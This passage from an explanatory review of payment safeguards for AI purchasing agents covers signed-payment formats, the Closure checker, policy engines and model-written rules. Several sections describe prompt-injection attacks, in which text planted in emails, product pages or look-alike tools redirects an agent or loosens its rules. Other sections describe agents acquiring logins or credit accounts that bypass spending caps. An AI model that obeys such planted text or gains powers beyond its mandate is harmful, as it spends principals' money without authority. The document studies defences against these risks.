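The condition on recipients matters because a thief who steals the supplier's key can use the supplier's allowance to pay someone else. But it also excludes cases where the office would probably consider the supplier paid, such as when the supplier draws $38 from an allowance and sends it straight to its own account at an exchange. You and colleagues therefore also report a looser version of the test, in which money sent by an approved payee counts as paid to that payee. Permit2 signatures and Permit2 allowances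 can then pass if the payee is the spender. ERC-20 allowances still fail because they never expire.

### ERC-3009 payments

An ERC-3009 payment is a signed instruction to a token contract to make one transfer. Kim, Britz and Knott (2020), in *ERC-3009*, proposed it partly because of the problems with ERC-20 allowances, including the habit of granting infinite ones. The standard is still a draft, but USDC supports it, and x402 wallets usually sign payments of this kind. For the printer paper, the signed fields would be:

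- payer: the office's account
- recipient: the supplier's address
- amount: 38 USDC
- valid after: the time of signing
- valid before: the end of Friday
- nonce: a random number

Anyone can submit the payment and pay the fee. The token contract checks the signature, the times and whether the nonce is unused. It then moves exactly $38 to the supplier and marks the nonce as used, so a second submission fails. No allowance remains for anyone to draw on later. Because the nonces are random, a payer can sign several payments at once without waiting for each to settle.

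A payment in the ERC-3009 format still breaks the mandate if it names a look-alike seller, expires after the mandate does, or contains an amount with the wrong number of decimals.

### A permit for $285.09

One object in the experiment was a permit for 285.09 USDC, exactly the mandate's cap. It named an approved payee as the spender. The attack ran as follows:

1. The wallet signed the permit, which had a deadline 30.8 hours later.
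2. The attacker submitted it at once, which created an allowance of 285.09 USDC.
3. The mandate expired 46.4 hours after signing.
4. Thirty days after that, the attacker used the allowance to send the full amount to their own address.

The wallet would have shown the right payee, amount, token and chain for the permit, with a deadline inside the mandate's window. The money still went to the wrong recipient at the wrong time. The permit passed simulation, a check of its fields and expiry against the mandate, and a policy that allows only known addresses.

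Lundfall, who wrote the permit standard, suggests a short deadline if an owner worries that someone will delay submitting a permit. That wouldn't have helped here, because the attacker submitted the permit immediately and waited to spend the allowance. An ERC-3009 payment with the same payee, amount and deadline would have stopped this attack, since its deadline applies to the transfer and the attacker can't change the recipient.

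You et al. recommend that wallets describe what a signature allows instead of listing its fields. An accurate description of this permit would be that whoever controls the spender's key can send up to $285.09 to any address until the owner revokes the allowance.

### The objects and the attacks

The 2,130 objects came from 13 families, including ordinary transfers, allowances, permits, ERC-3009 payments, Permit2 signatures and delegations. Each object had its own mandate, with a cap between $1 and $500 and an expiry between one hour and seven days away.

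Some objects implemented their mandate correctly. Others had a fault that careless software or a dishonest shop might introduce. In one group, the recipient's address differed from the approved payee's but had the same first and last four characters. In others, the software had read cents as dollars, set the deadline too late or signed the same payment twice after a retry. The researchers generated 30 objects for each combination of fault and family that made sense.

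The experiment ran 62,979 test programs against these objects. A program could take up to eight steps, such as waiting, submitting the object or drawing on an allowance. Some programs tested likely weak points, for example by submitting a payment one second after the mandate expired. The experiment also ran 20 random programs against each object, or 42,600 in all.

An object counted as a violation if any program moved money in a way its mandate forbade. The programs found 1,680 violations, and the other 450 objects passed. These numbers don't show what share of real signatures is unsafe, because the researchers decided how many faulty objects to generate.

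### What the usual checks accepted

| Check | How it decides | Violations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Runs the intended payment once and looks at the result | 840 of 1,680 |
| Simulation with a residual-allowance check | Also rejects objects that create or leave an allowance | 630 of 1,680 |
| Field comparison | Compares the displayed payee, amount, asset and chain with the mandate | 570 of 1,680 |
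| Field comparison with expiry | Also requires an expiry date no later than the mandate's | 295 of 1,680 |
| Address allow-list policy | Requires known addresses, a limited allowance and a matching amount, asset and chain | 646 of 1,680 |
| x402 verification, requirements taken from the mandate | Compares the payment with the requirements | 120 of 780 |
| x402 verification, requirements written by the merchant | Compares the payment with the requirements | 690 of 780 |

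Many wallets simulate a transaction before the user signs, to show how it will change the user's balance. This works well against a payment that immediately does something wrong, such as sending a different token. But a simulation follows only one course of events, so a payment that stays valid for three weeks too long looks correct when simulated today. A permit also looks harmless, because it changes no balance until someone uses the allowance.

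Rejecting leftover allowances catches 210 more violations but still misses late deadlines and delegations that remain usable after the intended payment. The result can also change between the simulation and the real transaction. *Transaction Simulation Spoofing*, a report by the security vendor Scam Sniffer, describes a user who lost 143.45 ETH (about $460,895) after a phishing site altered a contract in that interval.

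Field comparison with expiry did best among the checks the table reports for all 1,680 violations, but a strict check can also reject valid objects. Without an exception for Permit2, field comparison with expiry rejects every object that gives the Permit2 contract its initial allowance. The address allow-list policy, modelled on rules that some smart accounts use, rejected 108 of the 450 valid objects.

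The x402 result depends on whose requirements the payment has to meet. An x402 facilitator checks the payment against the shop's own price demand. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026), a security analysis of x402, likewise requires facilitators to match payments to the requirements the server declares. This protects a shop against a buyer who underpays, but it doesn't protect a buyer against a look-alike seller, because a seller that writes its own address into the requirements will get a matching payment.

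When the researchers took the requirements from the mandate instead, verification caught the look-alike sellers. It still accepted 120 violations because it compared a payment's deadline only with the current time. A payment that remained valid after the mandate expired therefore passed.

In a second set of runs, the test account held realistic balances, including 2,000 USDC. The attacks took a total of $195,819 through objects that broke only the recipient or time terms, and a check on the amount alone would have accepted all of them. The danger of a wrong amount depended on the kind of object. An ERC-3009 payment for a trillion times too much failed for lack of funds, but the same mistake in an allowance let the attacker take the whole balance.

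### The 265 objects that passed two checks

A wallet could combine field comparison with expiry and the address allow-list policy. In the experiment, 265 violations passed both.

| Objects | Number | Why the two checks missed them |
|---|---|---|
| Permits, Permit2 one-time signatures and Permit2 allowances with the payee as spender | 90 | Every displayed field was correct, but the spender could pay someone else, and permits also left an allowance with no expiry |
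| Payments and delegations that became valid before the mandate began | 90 | The checks looked at the end of the window but not the start |
| Pairs of payments and periodic delegations slightly above the cap | 55 | The checks didn't work out the total |
| Pairs of signatures for the same payment | 30 | Each signature was within the cap, but the two together exceeded it |

If the confirmation for a $38 payment is lost and the office's agent signs a second $38 payment, each signature passes a field comparison, but anyone who holds both signatures can make the office pay $76.

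Some of these 265 objects are more dangerous than others. The 55 just above the cap exceed it by only a few base units, or a few millionths of a dollar in USDC, so they mainly test a checker's arithmetic and don't represent a noticeable loss. Developers could also fix field comparison by checking the start time for the early payments and adding up the amounts for the pairs.

The 90 permits and Permit2 objects are harder to handle because their fields already match the mandate. Under the strict definition, a wallet can only refuse them. The looser definition reduces violations by 60, to 1,620. Those 60 are presumably the Permit2 objects in this group, since the looser definition allows an approved payee to direct its own money. Someone who trusts the supplier to keep its key safe can reasonably accept them. The 30 permits fail under both definitions.

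### How Closure decides

You and colleagues built a checker named Closure, about 230 lines of Python that a wallet can run before it signs. Closure uses the rules of the contract that will carry out the transfer to work out the chain, the asset, the possible recipients, the largest total and the times at which money can move. It finds that the $285.09 permit allows transfers to any recipient, up to a total of $285.09, with no end date. It then compares each result with the mandate and refuses to approve the permit because of the recipient and the time.

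An x402 payment through Permit2 puts the shop's address in the witness, which protects the buyer only if the spender's contract enforces it. The official x402 contract does, but a malicious one could ignore the address. Closure therefore keeps a registry of contracts with trusted code and treats any other contract as able to pay anyone.

Closure accepted none of the 1,680 violations and rejected none of the 450 valid objects. For every violation, it identified exactly the terms that the attacks had broken. It accepted 300 violations when the researchers removed the comparison of times, 360 when they removed the comparison of recipients, and 434 when they removed the comparison of amounts. The median check took at most 12 microseconds for any family, so it should be fast enough for a wallet to use.

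The researchers also tried Closure with x402's own payment software on a local blockchain. A buyer had approved up to 25 USDC for one shop, and a purchase for 25 USDC went through. Closure then refused to send 25 USDC to another address or 26 USDC to the approved shop. Both amounts were below the 40 USDC that the payment software would have allowed and the 75 USDC that the buyer still had.

To use Closure, a wallet first has to translate the mandate into the supplier's blockchain address, the right token contract and the amount in base units. If the wallet looks up the wrong supplier address, Closure will approve a payment to it. As with a delegation, the address should come from the office's own records.

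### Tests of the researchers' own work

A perfect score is easier to achieve when the same people write the checker, the test objects and the attacks. If the researchers had overlooked a way to misuse a permit, it could have been absent from both Closure and the attack programs, and their results could still have matched. The researchers added two more tests to reduce this risk.

The first used a fuzzer, a program that automatically tries many sequences of operations. It ran 64 sequences of 200 steps against each of 71 objects, 56 of which were known violations. It found a forbidden transfer for 49 of the 56 and none for the valid objects. Five of the seven misses required an exact time or amount, and the other two required a particular sequence of steps. The fuzzer reused the researchers' functions for submitting objects and spending allowances, so it couldn't find attacks that needed other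 operations.

In the second test, the researchers deliberately weakened Closure's rules one at a time, for example by treating a permit's deadline as the end of spending, and checked whether the test objects revealed each change. The test objects revealed 21 of 22 changes, 15 of them through wrong decisions to accept or reject. The undetected change made no practical difference, because it replaced an infinite allowance with a finite one that was still larger than any cap. This is good evidence that the test objects exercise the rules Closure has, but weaker evidence about whether Closure is missing a rule it should have.

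Closure and the attack programs disagreed in some cases during development. The researchers inspected each case and every time corrected the test software, not Closure. Some of the errors were clear, such as a program that let an attacker use one signed transaction twice. But the perfect agreement came after this debugging, so it doesn't measure the error rate for new kinds of signature.

The researchers also prove that Closure never underestimates what an object allows, provided that the trusted contracts follow the model's rules. They argue that an outdated registry can cause only needless refusals, which is true when the registry is missing a new contract. A listed contract whose code changes is a greater risk. *Signed but Unbound*, by the same team, notes that USDC is upgradeable. If an upgrade changed what a signature permits, Closure could give the wrong answer until someone revised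 its rules.

The experiment's design also limits its findings. The researchers generated the objects rather than collecting them from real wallets, so the experiment can't show how often agents sign unsafe ones. It also excludes card payments. Most of the runs used a substitute for the USDC contract, although the local purchases used Circle's own code. In the model, ordinary transfers happen as soon as a wallet signs and sends them, but on Ethereum they can wait before entering a block. For a mandate with a deadline, You and colleagues therefore advise that wallets refuse ordinary transfers and use a format that enforces the deadline.

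### Which order the payment is for

An ERC-3009 payment fixes the recipient but not the order it pays for. If an office places two $38 orders, a shop that checks only the payee and the amount can't tell which order a payment covers. Someone could then use one payment to claim both orders.

*Signed but Unbound* examines how often such confusion could arise, using a sample of 26,653 real ERC-3009 payments in USDC on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, from May to November 2026. The median payment was about half a cent. In short slices of equal length, 40.1% of the payments had the same payer, payee and amount as another payment that was valid at the same time. This is the share of payments that a careless shop could confuse, and it doesn't measure how many shops did so.

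A wallet can prevent this by replacing the random nonce with a hash of the order's terms. The shop computes the hash from its own quote and accepts only a payment that matches it. In tests on copies of the USDC contract, an attack that swapped orders succeeded in all 300 trials with a random nonce and in none with the hash.

At least 98.7% of the sampled payments used the variant that anyone holding the signature can submit. The holder can't redirect the money but can delay the payment until it expires. Half of the payments that the researchers could decode had less than five minutes left when they settled. By contrast, an office that signs on Monday with a Friday deadline gives the holder four days. It would be safer for the agent to sign only when it is ready to buy, with a deadline a few minutes away.

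### The five test payments under Closure

Suppose the office's mandate allows at most $40 in USDC to the supplier by Friday, the agent pays with ERC-3009, and the wallet runs Closure before each signature. In the second column, the wallet also adds up the payments it has already signed under the mandate.

| Test payment | Closure checks each signature alone | Closure with a running total |
|---|---|---|
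| 1. The right order | Passes | Passes |
| 2. A gift card from the same supplier | Passes | Passes |
| 3. Payment to a look-alike seller | Fails | Fails |
| 4. Five payments by a retry loop | All five pass if the agent signs each time | Only the first passes |
| 5. The right order, three weeks late | Fails | Fails |
| Most that the agent can spend | $40 per signature, with no total limit before Friday | $40 |

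The retry loop gets through the first column because authority closure is defined for one signed object at a time and leaves out the office's other signatures. Closure can add up two ERC-3009 payments if the wallet presents them as a pair, and it refused all 30 retry pairs in the experiment. But an agent in a retry loop requests signatures one after another. Unless the wallet keeps a record of the earlier ones, the $40 cap works like the ceiling in an AIP token.

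The gift card passes because Closure checks a payment's effects, not its purpose, and the right order would have had the same effects. Putting a hash of the order in the nonce wouldn't stop the purchase either, because the hash would only prove which order the $38 paid for.

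## Policy engines that examine the whole transaction

Closure let the gift card through because it saw only where the money could go. A policy engine, which sits outside the agent and permits, refuses or escalates each proposed payment, can also examine the order behind the payment. AESP's engine used amounts, addresses and times. An engine can use product codes and the wording of the task as well, provided that the information comes from somewhere the agent can't alter. For the printer paper, the process would run as follows:

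1. The agent sends a proposal made up of fixed fields, such as the payee, the amount and the product code. It doesn't hold the signing key.
2. The engine adds facts from other sources, such as the supplier's address in the office's records, the time, and any earlier payments for the same task.
3. The engine applies its rules and permits the payment, refuses it or passes it to a person.
4. If the engine permits the payment, a separate signer signs it.
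5. The engine stores a record of the decision.

### A format for proposals and a format for decisions

Policy engines and wallets from different companies need common formats for describing proposals and decisions. Alqithami reviewed 317 works on agents and blockchains, compared more than 20 systems, and proposed two such formats as a direction for research. A Transaction Intent Schema would let an agent state its goal in an unambiguous form that works across systems. A Policy Decision Record would let an auditor verify how an engine applied its policy.

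For the printer paper, the two documents might contain these fields:

| Document | Field | Value for the printer paper |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Task | The number that the office gave this task |
| Intent | Goods | One box, by product code, from the supplier's signed order |
| Intent | Payee | The supplier's address |
| Intent | Asset and blockchain | USDC on Ethereum |
| Intent | Amount | $38, including delivery |
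| Intent | Latest payment time | End of Friday |
| Decision | Payment approved | A hash of the exact payment |
| Decision | Rules applied | The version in force at that moment |
| Decision | Evidence | The signed order, the office's address record and the list of earlier payments |
| Decision | Result | Permitted, with the outcome of each test |
| Decision | Human approver | None needed |
| Decision | Validity | One use, within five minutes |

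The version of the rules matters because the rules may change. If the office removes the supplier from its list in December, an auditor who applies the December rules to a November payment to that supplier will wrongly conclude that the engine made a mistake.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes a broader record, called an evidence envelope, that would add the seller's quote, the completed payment, proof of delivery and the outcome of any escalation to a person. A decision record can show why the engine permitted the $38 purchase, and the envelope could also show whether the paper arrived. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* reports that no common standard for such evidence has emerged.

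### Signing exactly what the engine approved

An approval is useful only if it applies to the payment that the signer signs. Suppose the engine approves $38 for the supplier and returns an approval number. The agent then gives the signer that number and a payment to a look-alike seller. If the signer checks only that the number is valid, it signs the wrong payment. The same can happen by mistake if the software that prepares the final payment uses the wrong number of decimals.

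To prevent this, the engine should examine the final payment, x, and put its hash, H(x), in the decision record. When the signer receives a payment y, it applies this rule:

sign only if H(y) = H(x), the approval has not expired, and nobody has used it before.

Some payment formats make this easier than others. An ordinary Ethereum transaction includes a fee and a sequence number, and the wallet may need to change either one while the transaction waits. Any such change also changes the hash, so the engine has to approve the payment again. An ERC-3009 payment contains no fee, so the engine can approve the complete message in advance.

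Matching hashes prove that the payment hasn't changed, but not that it does what the agent's proposal described, so the engine must work out the payment's effects itself, as Closure does. The facts behind an approval can also change. If the office removes a supplier one minute after the engine approves a payment to it, the signer may still hold a valid approval. In their work on runtime authorisation, Zhu and Wang repeat the checks when the action happens and use up a single-use permit in the same step. They warn that checking in one process and then calling an unconnected process to act does not give the same protection.

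### A typed rule for the printer paper

For this order, a typed rule could permit a payment only if all of these conditions hold:

- The payee is the supplier's address in the office's records.
- The payment is in USDC on Ethereum, in a format that pays only that address and expires by the end of Friday.
- The supplier's signed order lists either one full-size box or two half-size packs, and nothing else.
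- The total, including delivery, is at most $40.
- The engine has not already approved a payment for this task. If the payment passes, the engine marks the task as used.

A policy engine can express the choice between one box and two half-size packs in a short line of code, which AP2's line-items condition couldn't do. The last condition uses the office's task number because an agent that restarts its purchase may get a new order number from the shop each time. If a confirmation goes missing, the engine should keep the task marked as used until it has proof that the payment failed.

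The engine's decision on the gift card depends on where the description of the goods comes from. In the first column below, the engine uses the supplier's signed order, and in the second it relies on the agent's own description.

| Test payment | Goods from the supplier's signed order | Goods described by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The right order | Passes | Passes |
| 2. A gift card from the same supplier | Fails | Passes if the agent calls it paper |
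| 3. Payment to a look-alike seller | Fails | Fails |
| 4. Five payments by a retry loop | Only the first passes | Only the first passes |
| 5. The right order, three weeks late | Fails | Fails |
| Most that the agent can spend | $40 | $40 |

Here the office's own engine checks the goods, whereas AP2 leaves that check to the supplier. A dishonest supplier could still sign an order for paper and send a gift card, but the office would then have the supplier's signed statement that it had bought paper.

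This rule gives the right answer for all five payments, but only because somebody wrote it for this one order, and writing it would take longer than buying the paper.

### Language models that write the rules

A language model can reduce this work by writing the rules, which ordinary code then enforces. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to tool calls, the structured requests through which an agent sends an email or makes a payment. A Progent rule names a tool and restricts its inputs, for example by allowing payments to only one recipient. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can try another way to finish the task.

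The model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions, then compares the old and new rules. Let A be the set of calls that the old rules allow and A′ the set that the new ones allow:

the change is a narrowing if every call in A′ is also in A.

Progent automatically applies changes that narrow an agent's permissions, but changes that add permissions need approval. Suppose the office's agent starts with permission only to search suppliers' catalogues. Once it has found the paper, the model proposes a rule that allows payments of up to $40 to the approved supplier. This adds a permission, so somebody has to approve it. When the supplier quotes $38, the model can lower the limit to $38 without approval. If text on a product page then leads the model to propose adding a look-alike seller,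 that change also needs approval.

The solver guarantees that permissions can't grow unnoticed, but the initial permissions may still be wrong, and the person who approves additions may not read them.

Conseca, the system in Tsai and Bagdasarian's *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), protects the rule-writing model differently. It shows the model only the user's request and other information the developer trusts, such as the date and the user's contacts. The model never reads incoming emails or web pages, so an attacker can't plant instructions for it there. Beside each rule, the model writes a short reason that a person can check. But the model may lack information it needs. If the office manager tells the agent to "buy what the facilities team asked for in today's email", the model can't write a precise rule because it can't read that email.

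CaMeL, a related system, plans the task before the agent sees any untrusted text. Tsai and Bagdasarian describe an isolated model that writes the plan as a small program and a special interpreter that tracks which values came from untrusted sources. In the paper example, a web page could supply the price but couldn't add a payment to somebody else. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires developers to change the agent's internal design and reduces how much the agent gets done. They also criticise Conseca and DRIFT, another system with model-written rules, for lacking a check like their solver's.

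### Attack success, completed tasks and delay

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated attacks. The first, *AgentDojo* (2024), contains 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and team messaging, along with 629 security test cases in which text planted in emails, files or web pages is meant to redirect the agent. The second, Agent Security Bench, has ten scenarios. Tsai and Bagdasarian ran Conseca on 20 email and file tasks of their own, five times each.

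| Test | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo | 39.9% without rules, 1.0% with them | About the same |
| Progent on Agent Security Bench | 70.3% without rules, 3.9% with them | About the same |
| Conseca on 20 tasks | One planted email, which misled the agent only without rules | 14.0 without rules, 12.0 with them |

The Progent figures come from a deliberately permissive setup that automatically approved every added permission. With a person reviewing the rules, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. That result assumes a careful reviewer who would never let the agent send money to unrestricted recipients or add an attacker's address. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval.

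Most of the remaining failures on Agent Security Bench involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Human-written rules stopped these attacks too. Similarly, a list of known addresses can distinguish the look-alike seller from the legitimate one when a model can't tell them apart from their descriptions.

The agent in the main tests ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Newer models may be less vulnerable to begin with. Against Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, 6.8% of the attacks succeeded without any added defence and 0.5% succeeded with Progent.

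Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steered the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the information could change it, and that even a person couldn't tell. That is a fair limit for a system that controls tool calls, but buyers face this problem too. In the AP2 tests described earlier, a merchant's false claims could lead an agent to a more expensive product. The 1.0% figure doesn't cover such attacks, and the typed rule for the printer paper would allow a $38 box when an equivalent one cost $31.

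Some tasks failed under Conseca because its strict rules refused a step that the task didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the simple agent couldn't find another way. A fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion completed about as many tasks (12.2) but didn't stop the planted email. A fixed policy that blocked every change completed none. Conseca had the advantage of applying different rules to different tasks. It let the agent forward emails when the user had asked it to carry out the requests in urgent emails, and refused when the user had asked for something else. This evidence is early, since the test used only one planted email and 20 invented tasks.

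Checks in ordinary code add little delay. Zhu and Wang measured a median of about 2 milliseconds for a full sequence of checks, with 99% of runs taking 3.6 milliseconds or less. Their timing excludes storage, networks and outside services, so a real purchase would take longer. An engine that calls a language model to check each payment must also wait for at least one model reply. The added delay and cost would be negligible for a box of paper, but an agent that pays half a cent for each web request might spend more on the check than on the payment.

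### A model that judges each payment

In Progent and Conseca, a model writes the rules but code decides on each action. With an interpretive check, the model itself decides whether each payment fits the task. It could refuse the gift card, accept the half-size packs, and apply a condition such as "suitable for an inkjet printer" even if the office has no product code for it.

The Progent results don't show that such a judge works. The most similar defence in those tests asks a model, before the task starts, which tools the agent will need. It did worse than Progent because it ignored the inputs to each tool. In a payment task, a filter like this has to either block the payment tool or let the agent pay anyone.

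Models can also serve as detectors, which scan incoming text for planted instructions but don't check whether a payment fits the task. Shi and colleagues found that three detectors missed many AgentDojo attacks and raised many false alarms. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a detector cut the share of tasks that a GPT-4o agent completed under attack from 60.9% to 32.0%, and from 78.2% to 34.5% on banking tasks. Some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information that the task needs, such as the details of a bill to pay, so even an agent that ignores the attack can't finish. This lowers the scores both with and without the detector, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

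False alarms would be a problem for a judge too, because most payments are wanted. Suppose an office makes 1,000 wanted payments and 10 unwanted ones. A judge that catches 90% of the unwanted payments and wrongly flags 5% of the wanted ones raises 59 alarms, 50 of them false. A person who reviews these alarms will soon expect each one to be a mistake, much like the VA officials who approved routine-looking orders.

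The judge also needs a description of what the seller is offering, but the product page may contain planted text. An engine can reduce this risk by giving the judge only the fields of the signed order, though the seller still writes the product title. The safest version replaces the title with an entry from a catalogue the office trusts. A typed rule over product codes could then perform many of the same checks.

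Some systems wait until delivery to judge a transaction. Mao and colleagues describe the Agent Commerce Protocol from Virtuals, a platform for creating and trading agents, in which a third party holds the payment in escrow. An "evaluator agent" then decides whether the seller delivered what the two sides agreed, and the system pays the seller or returns the money. An evaluator that received a gift card code instead of a report could refuse to release the payment. Examining the delivery gives the evaluator better evidence than a description would, but anyone who deceives or takes over the evaluator can release the money. For the printer paper, the evaluator would also need a trustworthy report of what was in the box.

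### Maintenance and private information

Someone still has to take responsibility for the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. Progent includes tools that find badly formed rules and overlapping conditions, but they can't detect that the office has entered last year's supplier.

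The same paper warns that planted text could lead the system to loosen its own rules during a task. Progent's approval step protects well against this when somebody uses it. With automatic approval, the protection depends on the model that writes the rules. Shi and colleagues tested that case with three attacks on the rule-writing process, which raised the attack success rate only slightly. An office could avoid most of the risk by having a person approve every new payee, since the list of payees rarely changes.

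Interpretive checks raise a privacy problem that spending caps do not. Enforcing a cap requires knowing only that the agent wants to spend $38. To judge whether a purchase makes sense, a model may need the original request, the office's stock levels or an email about a confidential project. If another company runs the model, that company receives the information. Conseca's trusted context already included email addresses and the names of files and folders.

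The decision record can also leak information, especially if others can read it. An office could publish a hash of its policy instead of the policy itself, but it would need to add a secret random value before hashing. Otherwise, anyone could find a hidden $40 limit by hashing every amount from $1 to $1,000 and comparing the results. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* suggests that zero-knowledge proofs may eventually show that a payment followed a policy without revealing the policy, but describes them as a specialised technique that can't replace oversight by the institution. Even with such a proof, the model that makes the judgement would still need access to the request.

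### Hard caps below, judgement above

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (August 2026) accepts that judgement is unreliable and limits what that judgement can do. The hard constraints near the wallet, mentioned in the first section, hold even if the software above them misbehaves. A separate layer interprets the mandate, deciding, for example, whether a permitted payee is also appropriate and when to ask a person. The paper keeps this layer off the blockchain because rules there are rigid, expensive and often too public for a company's internal policies.

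For the printer paper, the combined rule would be:

pay only if the caps pass, the typed rules pass, and either the judge or a person approves.

In this arrangement, the judge can refuse a payment that the lower layer would allow, but it can't allow one that the lower layer refuses. Even if a seller controls every answer the judge gives, the agent can spend at most $40, with the approved supplier, by Friday. If the office has left out the test on product codes, the worst result is that the agent buys a $40 gift card. The guarantee no longer holds if the person who reviews an escalated payment can raise the cap with the same click that approves it. Raising a cap should require a separate procedure, as in AESP.

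The paper recommends matching human review to the risk. The agent could make a small payment to an approved data service without asking. A person would review a new payee, an unusual amount or a change to the wallet's permissions, and a serious anomaly would suspend the agent's access. The office's agent could reorder paper automatically but would need approval for its first order from a new stationer.

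A model's stated confidence can also help determine whether a payment needs review. Low confidence should send the payment to a person, because the agent may have misunderstood the task. The paper adds that very high confidence may also deserve review when the request is ambiguous, since an attacker can make an agent appear certain. These principles are sensible, but the paper supports them only by argument and reports no measured error rates. An office would have to test its own thresholds and retest them after a model update, which can change the judge's behaviour even though the wallet's rules stay the same.

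### Powers that cost nothing

The checks described so far decide whether a payment should go ahead. Some purchases also give the agent a new power, such as a login, a rented server or another agent that works for it. In September 2026, Zhu and Wang argued that the amount spent does not measure this power. Their example, described in the section on model budgets, is a $20 computing service that returned an administrator's login. The payment for that service passes every one of these checks.

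The office could have the same problem before it pays anything. Suppose the supplier offers trade accounts that let customers order now and pay in 30 days, and the agent opens one. Opening the account is free, so the running total doesn't change and no cap applies. The agent can then order $500 worth of toner on credit, and the wallet's engine has no payment to check until the invoice arrives.

A refund causes a similar mismatch. Suppose the agent buys a $20 subscription, receives a login and gets its money back, but the login keeps working. If the budget treats the refund as money never spent, the agent can repeat this. After k rounds,

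net spending = $0, working logins = k.

Zhu and Wang prove this more generally. If two purchases leave identical payment records but give the agent different powers, a check based only on those records must treat them alike. This is the equal-amounts argument from the first section, applied to the whole transaction. An engine can check the payee, price, product and deadline and still miss what the agent will be able to do afterwards.

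### Checking a login before the agent can use it

Zhu and Wang's answer is a second decision between delivery and use:

1. The engine checks and makes the purchase in the usual way.
2. A broker, a trusted component outside the agent, receives the login and keeps it in quarantine.
3. The broker asks the provider what the login actually permits, including its role, its network access and whether the agent can pass it on. If an important fact is missing, the broker assumes the most powerful possibility or refuses.
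4. The broker compares the login with the principal's limits and with everything the agent already holds.
5. If the login passes, the agent gets a reference to it, never the login itself. The broker checks each protected use and issues a permit that works once.

The fourth step can enforce limits that a budget can't express. For example, an agent might be allowed to read private data or to publish online, but not both. Either permission is harmless alone, but an agent with both could publish the private data. Another limit might allow only one working sub-agent at a time, whatever it costs.

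The broker keeps a single count of all the powers that come from the same issuer and belong to the same controller under the same policy. An agent therefore can't start a new count by obtaining a second grant, as it could if each grant had its own spending cap. A refund doesn't reduce the count. The old login still counts until the provider confirms its deletion or the broker permanently blocks its use. In the office's case, the broker would find that the trade account allowed purchases on credit and withhold the account from the agent.

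Large cloud companies already make a similar distinction. Amazon's cloud service separates permission to start a server from permission to attach a particular role to it, because the role determines what the server can reach. Zhu and Wang want one such rule to cover many providers and types of resource.

The researchers tested the design on 60 constructed cases, covering paid services, usage quotas, computing environments, logins and sub-agents. It accepted all 20 safe cases and refused all 40 unsafe ones, and a separately written checker agreed each time. Six simpler checks, which used only information such as the amount or the mandate, accepted all 60. The researchers had built the cases to satisfy those checks, so the comparison shows that simpler checks can accept unsafe cases but doesn't measure how often this happens in real systems.

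Another test connected parts of two existing coding agents to a broker that started isolated programs on a local computer. Both safe runs finished, and none of the 16 unsafe runs started a program without authorisation. No language model chose the actions, and the tests involved no real purchases or cloud accounts. The tests show that the procedure works as designed on prepared cases, but they don't show that it works with an ordinary online shop.

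The broker needs more information than payment records contain. Its profile for AP2 uses 39 fields. AP2's own records supply eight, the provider must supply 13, such as details of the access it granted, and the broker works out the other 18. A provider can't take part if it offers no reliable way to check what a login permits. The quarantine also fails if the provider emails the password to an inbox the agent can read.

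A simpler solution for an office that buys only paper is to have the engine forbid the agent to open accounts, accept credit or buy anything that comes with a login. The broker makes more sense for an agent that rents servers or subscribes to data services, since that agent can't do its work without acquiring new powers.
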